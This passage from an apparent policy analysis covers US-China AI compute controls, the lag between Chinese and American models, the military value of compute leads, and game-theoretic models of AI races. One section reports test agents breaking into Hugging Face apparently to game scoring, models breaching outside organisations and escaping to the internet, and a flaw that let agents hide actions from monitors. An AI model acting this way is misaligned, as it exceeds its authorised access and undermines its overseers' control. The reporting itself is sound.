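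Several things could reduce that effect. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of this capacity is used only to recommend videos, the exemption for recommender systems could cover it. Chinese companies might also rent chips in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. Mint reports industry fears that small operators with only Chinese customers may smuggle their chips into China, which would lower the rented share of China's computing power without changing the total.

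BIS has at least kept the computing power that China rents from growing as fast as Chinese companies wanted. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips would have added about as much computing power as China already rents.

### Proposals to cap the ratio

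Some people want the law to set a minimum ratio of US to Chinese computing power instead of restricting chips by age. Representative John Moolenaar would let officials approve chip exports to China only while total US data-centre compute is at least ten times China's.

Phillips-Robins and Tan call the 50% cap a step in the right direction but too generous. They would accept a ratio of about 8 or 9 and add a limit on quality. American companies could sell chips up to the quality of the best ones China produces in commercial quantities. Read strictly, this limit would exclude the H200 for now, because the H200 is better than Huawei's 910C. The H200 would become eligible if Huawei delivers the Ascend 960DT in quantity in 2027.

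For a minimum ratio M, the largest import that keeps the ratio from falling below M is

q = U ÷ M − C.

With the earlier figures of 27 million and 2.7 million, Moolenaar's rule would allow no imports. A minimum ratio of 9 would allow 300,000 chips, and a minimum of 8 would allow 675,000. But if China had only 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the low end of ChinaTalk's range, a minimum of 8 would allow almost 1.6 million. If China had 4.8 million, the ratio would already be below 6, so no sales would be allowed. Officials would therefore be setting a quota smaller than the error in their estimate of China's computing power.

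A cap on the ratio is also a sliding scale, applied to quantity instead of chip age, so it loosens as American compute grows. Suppose again that the US total triples in a year while China's own supply doubles. Moolenaar's rule would then allow imports of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, three times CNAS's estimate for the 50% cap.

To enforce such a rule, officials would have to estimate China's existing chips, factory output, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. Epoch AI assumes they last three to six years. Moolenaar has proposed that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial research and that a mistake would affect a whole year of orders. The chips would keep working long after anyone corrected the mistake. They suggest adding industry sources and deciding in advance whether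 it is worse to sell too many chips or too few.

A national total is also a poor guide to how many chips can work together, so two countries with the same total could differ greatly in the size of the largest model they can train. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

No one has explained why the right number is 10 rather than 5 or 20. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. The proposed numbers are all close to the ratio of early 2026, so they look chosen more to preserve the existing lead than to reflect what the United States needs.

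### Why models lag less than chips

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the compute ratio might suggest. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, shows Chinese models trailing by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI also estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. This is less direct evidence because, although most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, some American ones do too.

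The gap is very small on Arena, a well-known website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On a chess-style rating scale, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web (2026) describes the lead as less than 3%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Many everyday questions are also too easy to separate the best models.

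To compare the lag in models with the lead in chips, one can turn the earlier formula around:

T = d × log₂(R).

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress translates a ratio of 16 into a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so this implies one doubling every three and a quarter months. American compute grows much more slowly, doubling every seven and a half months at CNAS's figure of threefold a year, so four doublings would take about two and a half years. The 13 months make sense only if better algorithms count too, since they let developers get more out of the same chips.

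The measured lag is only about half of those 13 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually better one. CNAS (2026) notes that many developers use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. It reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for taking capabilities from American systems without permission. Anthropic says China's progress comes partly from such "distillation attacks", as well as from talent and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the Chinese government has rejected the accusations.

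ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar numbers, with a lag of six to seven months now and a predicted 13 to 14 if China could not follow the United States. But it attributes the difference to all the advantages of following, which it calls "drafting". Chinese developers can copy proven American methods, buy similar training data more cheaply, read published research and perhaps benefit from espionage. This seems a better explanation than distillation alone, because the longer lag is a prediction, and the difference between it and the measured lag includes every advantage of following as well as any error in the prediction.

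Chinese developers have also found ways to work around hardware limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to make up for the chips' slow links. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, argues that scarce computing power pushed Chinese firms towards such innovations. But these innovations have a limited effect on the gap, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American companies can apply them on far more chips.

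Rented and smuggled chips help explain how Chinese companies trained strong models when the best chip they could legally import was the H20. But the 16-fold lead in compute is based on the Institute for Progress's total for China. If that total already includes these chips, they don't explain why the lead produces a lag of only six or seven months.

The delay between buying chips and releasing a model may explain much more. A company has to install the chips, then develop, train and test a model, so a new model reflects the chips its developer had some time earlier. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied in part on chips imported before the October 2023 rule. If the models of 2026 reflect the compute ratio of 2025, the relevant figure may be closer to Epoch AI's 5 than to 16. A ratio of 5 is 2.3 doublings, or a lag of seven and a half months at three and a quarter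 months per doubling. That is close to the measured lag, even if distillation contributed nothing. The two ratios come from different methods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests distillation may explain less than the Institute for Progress assumes.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If distillation is the main reason, the gap should widen soon after American companies block it. If the delay matters more, the gap should widen in 2027 even without such measures, as American companies release models trained on the chips they bought in 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months. The rental rule and the campaign against distillation began at about the same time, so even a nine-month gap would not show which explanation is right unless researchers also knew when each company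 installed the chips it trained on.

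## What would a lead in computing power be worth to an armed force?

By late 2026 Chinese AI models were about seven months behind American ones, while the best American chip that China could apply to buy was two product lines old. Strategists disagree about what such gaps are worth in a war. Some think a lead is worth little until armed forces learn to use it, which can take decades. Others, including Jake Sullivan, think so many weapons and intelligence systems depend on computing that small advantages add up. Some AI developers and strategists expect AI to speed up AI research, which could make a lead of a few months decisive.

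### Inventions that armed forces failed to use

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI.

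Horowitz's main cautionary example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals were committed to the battleship and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that could strike targets itself. Knowing how carriers should be used wasn't enough either, since the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In Horowitz's other case, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly.

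Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that the United States overtook Britain before the First World War by using machine tools in almost every industry, even though it didn't have the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per factory worker as Britain or Germany. Ding therefore wants Washington to worry less about keeping chips from China and more about training people at home to use AI. He counts 159 American universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China.

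This argument is mostly about economic growth. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) acknowledged that it applies less to military power, where it may be right to give priority to who innovates first.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies armed forces directly, using electricity as the closest precedent for AI and comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was an early user of electric mines and, in 1904, of radio jamming, but it had few electrical engineers or companies to draw on. In 1914, one of its two armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. To check that Russia wasn't simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which don't need a broad electrical industry, and find that Russia came much closer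 to Britain. They acknowledge that one case can't establish a general rule.

The Russian example doesn't fit well with Ding's doubts about chip controls. Russia bought its transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and its industry could not replace them when the war cut off imports. Horowitz also allows that controls might work. If training powerful models stays very expensive, he expects military AI to spread more slowly, which would favour whoever is ahead. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and a rival may be able to steal one.

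Armed forces can take years to adopt a technology that is already available. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but needed about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea. If AI took as long to spread as electricity did, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That seems too slow for software, since the Maven targeting system had more than 100,000 users nine years after it began. Horowitz's theory helps to explain why Maven met less resistance than radio, since software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten anyone's status in the way that a drone that can replace a pilot does.

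There is plenty of recent evidence of resistance. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In Iraq in 2006, one of its brigades paired helicopters with drones and raised its mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later built such pairs into its helicopter units, but it used an ageing drone that some units left at home when they deployed, and it kept the programme going until 2025. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of these barriers, but possibly too late to help.

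If he is right, an extra year of lead in chips matters less than a Pentagon that puts them to use faster. But a lead that the US military is slow to use is still worth something if the PLA is slower. Ding finds that China is much slower than the United States at spreading new technology through its economy. He cites a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology, which ranks China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The index describes whole countries rather than armed forces, and was nine years old by 2026.

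### Gains in many systems at once

In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) repeats his 2022 argument that a lead in computing speeds up progress in almost every field of science and military power. In 2025, he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that chips were an input to national security advantage, whether they went into a weapon or trained a general model, and that he saw no reason to give a competitor that input.

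The history of electricity supports his point about breadth. Searchlights, electric gun firing and motors for moving ammunition brought modest improvements to warships, and Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity became militarily important because many such gains accumulated. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

How gains add up depends on how the systems fit together. If ten independent functions each improve by 5% and the effects multiply, the total gain is 63%. But many military tasks are sequences, and then the slowest steps limit the result:

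total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k),

where s is the share of the time that AI affects and k is how many times faster it makes that part. Suppose that a strike takes 12 hours, eight to find and identify the target and four to approve and carry out the attack. If AI makes the finding ten times as fast, the whole strike takes 4.8 hours, so it is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant analysis could only make it three times as fast.

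The 2026 war against Iran is a similar case. Steckler cites a US intelligence official as saying that image recognition raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days, they struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If they could process 5,000 a day throughout, they used about 7% of that capacity. By then, aircraft, munitions and decisions about what was worth hitting probably mattered more than computing power. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

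Supporters of a large lead can point to the "offset" strategies, in which the United States used technology to make up for an opponent's larger forces. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's bigger armies. This advantage shrank as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal, and by the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal.

The second offset is a better precedent for AI chips. In the 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, backed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors, all of which depended on American electronics. The full effect became visible only in the 1991 Gulf War, about 15 years later, so an 18-month lead in one component would not have been enough. The advantage lasted because the Soviet Union had trouble producing comparable electronics and because American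 forces had learned to use the new systems together.

In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third offset strategy, centred on AI and autonomous systems. This time commercial companies develop most of the technology, and China has many such companies.

If gains accumulate, a larger lead is always better, which fits Sullivan's call in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible". But in his 2024 speech at the National Defense University, he warned that a country with the best models could still lose the advantage to competitors that deployed theirs faster. His 2026 article cites Ding on the same point.

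### Could a few months become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead so large that its owner could dominate the world. In the argument that AI could produce one, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress for whichever country has the best systems. That country then turns its better AI into military power before its rival can respond.

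Suppose American AI research becomes five times as fast once models reach a certain level, and Chinese models reach the same level seven months later. In those seven months American developers make as much progress as they would have made in 35 months at the old pace. Chinese developers then speed up too and remain seven months behind, but the gap in what the models can do is five times as large as before.

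Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something similar. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* recommends using export controls to keep a lead, building an alliance around it and eventually persuading rivals to give up competing with democracies. Labenz thought this amounted to regime change in China, which Sullivan said should not be an American aim. Sullivan did take *AI 2027* seriously. It describes a scenario in which AI research accelerates sharply within a few years, and he wanted the government to plan for that possibility without assuming it would happen.

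The last step, from better AI to military advantage, is the least certain. An AI system might design a better missile in a week, but engineers would still have to test it and factories would have to build it. Cyber operations are the main exception to this delay, because an armed force can use a better model almost at once. The advantage would also have to be great enough to overcome an opponent with nuclear weapons.

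By late 2026 there was some evidence of the acceleration itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the cost of the AI used by the company's median researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That would pay for four hours of a person's work at $150 an hour, so OpenAI evidently thinks its researchers get a lot out of these tools.

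Both figures measure use rather than progress. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, even though Claude writes most of the company's code. This may be because researchers also spend time choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. By the formula used for the 12-hour strike, if coding took 40% of a research team's time, doing it instantly would make the team only 1.7 times as fast.

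METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, tested this more directly using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had already made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each one-percent speed-up, so $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4% from human researchers. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

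The contest may also have been an unusually hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far reaches only the low branches. A new agent could bring a burst of progress that fades once it has found the improvements it is capable of finding. Progress would keep accelerating only if each generation of agents could find enough new improvements to build a better one.

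Economists often describe that condition with two rates. As AI software improves, it does more research, but the remaining problems also get harder. If research effort grows in proportion to S^a and difficulty in proportion to S^b, where S is the quality of the software, then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b).

Progress speeds up by itself if a is larger than b, and slows down if b is larger. More chips raise the growth rate in either case, because developers can run more agents and more experiments. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors work through simple models of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their aim is to find out whether to expect an acceleration (METR 2026), so they did not regard the question as settled.

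On this evidence, AI was helping AI researchers in 2026 but had not yet turned a lead of months into one of years. Better models could change that quickly, so people who take the argument seriously don't want to wait for proof.

### How much of an 18-month lead reaches the field?

Suppose that the United States has a chip 18 months before China does, and that both countries start a military programme as soon as they get it. Then

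lead in the field = 18 months + China's time to field − American time to field.

If the Chinese and American programmes take equally long, the whole lead remains, even if they take ten years. If China keeps to its schedule and the United States doesn't, the lead shrinks by the length of the American delay.

| Programme | Planned time | American delay that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 10 years | 15% overrun |
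| Drone | 2 years | 75% overrun |
| Software | 1 month | 18 missed monthly updates |

A 15% overrun would be a good result for a modern combat aircraft. Steckler puts the delays to the F-35, the main American fighter programme, at more than a decade. Aircraft programmes also start once in a generation, so a country that begins two years earlier can field its aircraft first despite having the older chip. Even if the lead survived, 18 months is only 5% of a 30-year service life, and both countries could fit newer computers later.

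Drone programmes vary much more. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. A programme like that could easily lose an 18-month lead. The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in less than a year, but its makers had copied an Iranian design, so its quick development owed little to any American lead in technology. Steckler also points out that drones need many simple chips, as well as batteries and rare earths, for which the United States depends heavily on China. A lead in data-centre chips doesn't reduce that dependence.

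Software that runs in a data centre keeps most of the lead, and monthly updates can renew it while American developers stay ahead. But military users get the roughly seven-month lead in models rather than the 18-month lead in chips. If the Pentagon took eight months longer than the PLA to approve a new model, the PLA would start using an equally good one a month before the Pentagon did. Such delays are realistic. Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution that he used AI tools much less as national security adviser than after he left office, partly because of the legal issues with classified computers and because the government is slow to adopt new technology.

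The lead is therefore most likely to survive in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning, which can use frontier models in data centres, and least likely to survive in aircraft and missiles, which can work well with old chips.

### Does any of this lead to one generation?

If adoption is the bottleneck, a one-generation lag may be more than the United States needs, or irrelevant. Withholding a better chip gains little when neither side can use it for ten years. The United States might do better to sell the chips and spend its effort on training, procurement and testing. Selling them would be a mistake, though, if the PLA could put them to use sooner than the US armed forces.

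If small gains add up across many systems, even a one-generation lead is worth having, and a two-generation lead is worth more. The number of chips also matters, since a large supply of H200s could improve more Chinese systems than a few Rubins. Anyone who holds this view needs to know how quickly the gains diminish, which Sullivan has never estimated.

If AI is about to speed up AI research, selling China any capable chip may be too risky. Research agents can run on older chips, and the number of agents each country can run matters more than the age of the chips. Labenz described one supporter of the controls as hoping that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. The chips that BIS approved for China would have increased Chinese computing power by about a third, making that ratio harder to reach. A planner who sees only a 10% chance of rapid acceleration might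 still refuse the sale, because a few months would matter so much if it happened. That planner would also have to accept the drawbacks of the controls in the 90% of cases where it didn't.

The main public arguments for a one-generation lag are not based on a military requirement. BIS named no military task in its January 2026 rule, and nobody had justified the two-generation practice of 2001 with one either. The Pentagon may have a classified study, but officials have not cited one.

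A derivation would have to start with a particular task, such as finding unknown flaws in American military networks faster than defenders can fix them. Analysts would then estimate A, the computing power at which a rival could do the task well enough to matter, and N, the number of chips its military could get for it. If p is the power of the best American chip and chip performance doubles every d years, then

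required lag = d × log₂(N × p ÷ A).

Suppose the task requires computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. A Rubin is worth about four H100s at 16 bits, and chip performance doubles every 1.43 years. If the PLA could get 100,000 chips, those chips would have to be 2.9 years behind Rubin to keep the PLA from reaching that level. With 200,000 chips, the lag would have to be 4.3 years, and with 25,000 or fewer, no lag would be needed. The required lag depends so much on the number of chips that a fixed lag makes little sense without a limit on quantity.

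Analysts would also have to allow for the time each side needs to field the system, for better algorithms that lower A every year, and for the sales and goodwill lost to a longer lag. Nobody knows A for most tasks, but the Pentagon could learn something about it by giving two headquarters staffs models released seven months apart and having them fight the same war game many times. If the staff with the older model did just as well, a lead of that size would be worth little for military planning, though it might still matter a great deal in cyber operations.

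## How could a race for computing power make AI itself more dangerous?

A developer seven months ahead of its rival can spend some of that time testing its model and still finish first, which it couldn't do if the two were level. This gives the United States a reason to keep China behind even if the lead has little military value. But trying to get ahead may also make both countries hurry, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to build AI that it can't control.

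### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

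A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − D, which gives it a payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

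(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D ÷ e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D ÷ e, or 1 if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but leave out most of these steps.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. The lead, D, is measured in the same units as safety, so D = 1 is a lead just long enough to take every precaution. If full precautions would delay a model by 28 months, a seven-month lead would be D = 0.25. Nobody has measured this delay or the enmity, so the percentages show how the risk changes with each but are not forecasts.

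In this derivation, the enmity is the trailing team's. How careful American developers can be without losing the race therefore depends on how much China would mind an American victory, and American policy can change that.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger usually grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities or when more teams take part. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

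| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A small cut to safety can decide the race when two teams know they are almost level, but it improves a team's chance of winning only a little when nobody knows who is ahead. With five teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader has less time to spare for safety.

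How safely the leading company acts depends on its lead over its nearest rival, and for OpenAI or Anthropic that rival is another American company. Chip controls don't lengthen that lead. This is a problem for the argument that a lead over China lets American companies be more cautious. They can use the time gained on China for caution only if they mind losing to each other much less than losing to China, or if something stops them from using that time to compete with each other.

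In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a better score brings victory. With m = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time. With m = 50 it wins more than 99% of the time, and as m grows further the result approaches D ÷ e again.

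More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a competitor win. The early work on the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States put far more money into speed than into safety. A race for computing power may also be fairly decisive, because developers know that more chips usually produce a better model, whereas they can't simply buy more new ideas.

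Emery-Xu and colleagues partly reverse the earlier finding about information. In their model, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when they keep them secret, unless decisiveness is high (above about 6 in their plotted example). They also study races in which either side's tests can cause a disaster, including the loser's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. The AI race is probably of this kind, since a model can do damage during testing even if its developer is behind.

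Secrecy has another drawback when developers can adjust their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. This problem can't arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams choose their level of safety only once.

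### When getting ahead backfires

A longer lead and a calmer rival both make the leader safer, but getting both is hard. Chip controls lengthen the lead but give China more reason to fear how the United States will use it.

The H200 sales show how close the balance could be. Sales up to the 50% cap would have lowered the US-China compute ratio from about 10 to 7.5. At the Institute for Progress's implied rate of one doubling every three and a quarter months, that costs

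3.25 × log₂(10 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 1.3 months

of lead. If the lead in models shrank by as much, from 7 months to 5.7, refusing the sale would keep it about 24% longer. In the model the refusal then makes the leader more careful only if it raises China's enmity by less than 24%.

A supporter of the controls could answer that China's leaders already see an American victory as close to a disaster, so the controls could add little enmity and would mainly affect the size of the lead. But a large lead may be least safe when enmity is already that high. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. A state that is far behind and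 can't bear to lose may see recklessness as its only chance of winning.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, may be the worse option even for a purely selfish government. Those who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other one does. But this reasoning takes the other country's choice as given. If American racing makes China more likely to race, Washington has to compare a race between two countries with a world in which AI develops more slowly.

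*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model, accepting such a risk can be rational. At e = 1 and D = 0.25, the leader knowingly accepts a 75% chance of disaster because any more caution would let its rival win.

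### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

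OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI started that run ten days later. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

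OpenAI had to stop again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

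Even a short pause led to real improvements. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 12% of a seven-month lead, and neither stopped all of its work. Nothing suggests that a Chinese company overtook it in the meantime. But OpenAI paused because its agents had already escaped, and there is no sign that it first worked out how much of the lead it could give up. If the lead left time for more caution, the company could have secured its systems before July.

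How companies release their models is better evidence of caution. According to ChinaTalk's article on a US slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The race model predicts this pattern, since in a decisive race the trailing team chooses only 1 − e times the leader's level of safety. But companies also hold models back for commercial reasons, and they can use an unreleased model to speed up their own research.

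### Calls for a slower pace

At the end of July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown of a year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he wants companies in democratic countries, and eventually the whole world, to coordinate their pace.

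According to Qian, Amodei also wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the measured lead of seven months to account for models that American companies haven't released, but nine months is still less than a year or two. By Amodei's reasoning, democracies would fall behind if they slowed down as much as he wanted, unless their lead grew or China slowed down too. This explains why he also asked for tighter export controls and measures against distillation, to give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

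President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead, arguing that the country must not lose it and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks had argued against slowing down. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". On this view, the country should never use its lead to slow down, however long that lead gets. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

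The lead might last longer than either Amodei or Sacks assumes. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies held their models back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would lose six months of material to learn from. Cutting American computing power would also shorten the lead less than it seems. At the Institute for Progress's rate, halving that power would shorten it by about three and a quarter months.

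This also reveals a tension in Amodei's plan. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from it by 90 to 99%. If such measures succeed, China will fall further behind, but its progress will depend less on American companies. An American slowdown would then do less to slow China, and each month of it would shrink the American lead by more.

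China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. The piece argues that China has good reasons to refuse, because a slowdown would freeze the race while the Americans are ahead. The reaction is some evidence that the American lead increases enmity, since Amodei's essay proposed both caution and a larger lead, and the Chinese government responded mainly to the lead.

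Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that companies would find it hard to agree on a pace because nobody can measure the frontier. He still prefers pacing to a complete pause.

American companies also had to think about each other. PYMNTS reports that Meta was speeding up its AI work while OpenAI paused. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, endorsed Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg resisted it. A company that expects Meta to keep going has a reason to hurry even if China is years behind.

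So companies used a little of the lead to be more careful, mostly after something had gone wrong, and the US government treated the lead as something to protect. This only weakly supports the idea that a longer lead would make AI safer, but it doesn't refute it, because with no lead the companies might not have paused even for 25 days.

### Is China racing at all?

All this assumes that China is trying to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which he wrote with Kristy Loke for The Wire China that year, argues that the race to AGI is between American companies. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the government had not made it a national priority. It wanted companies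 across the economy to adopt AI, to help end the country's reliance on cheap exports.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* updates the evidence to May 2026. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Chinese funding is smaller too. The developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article's author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for him.

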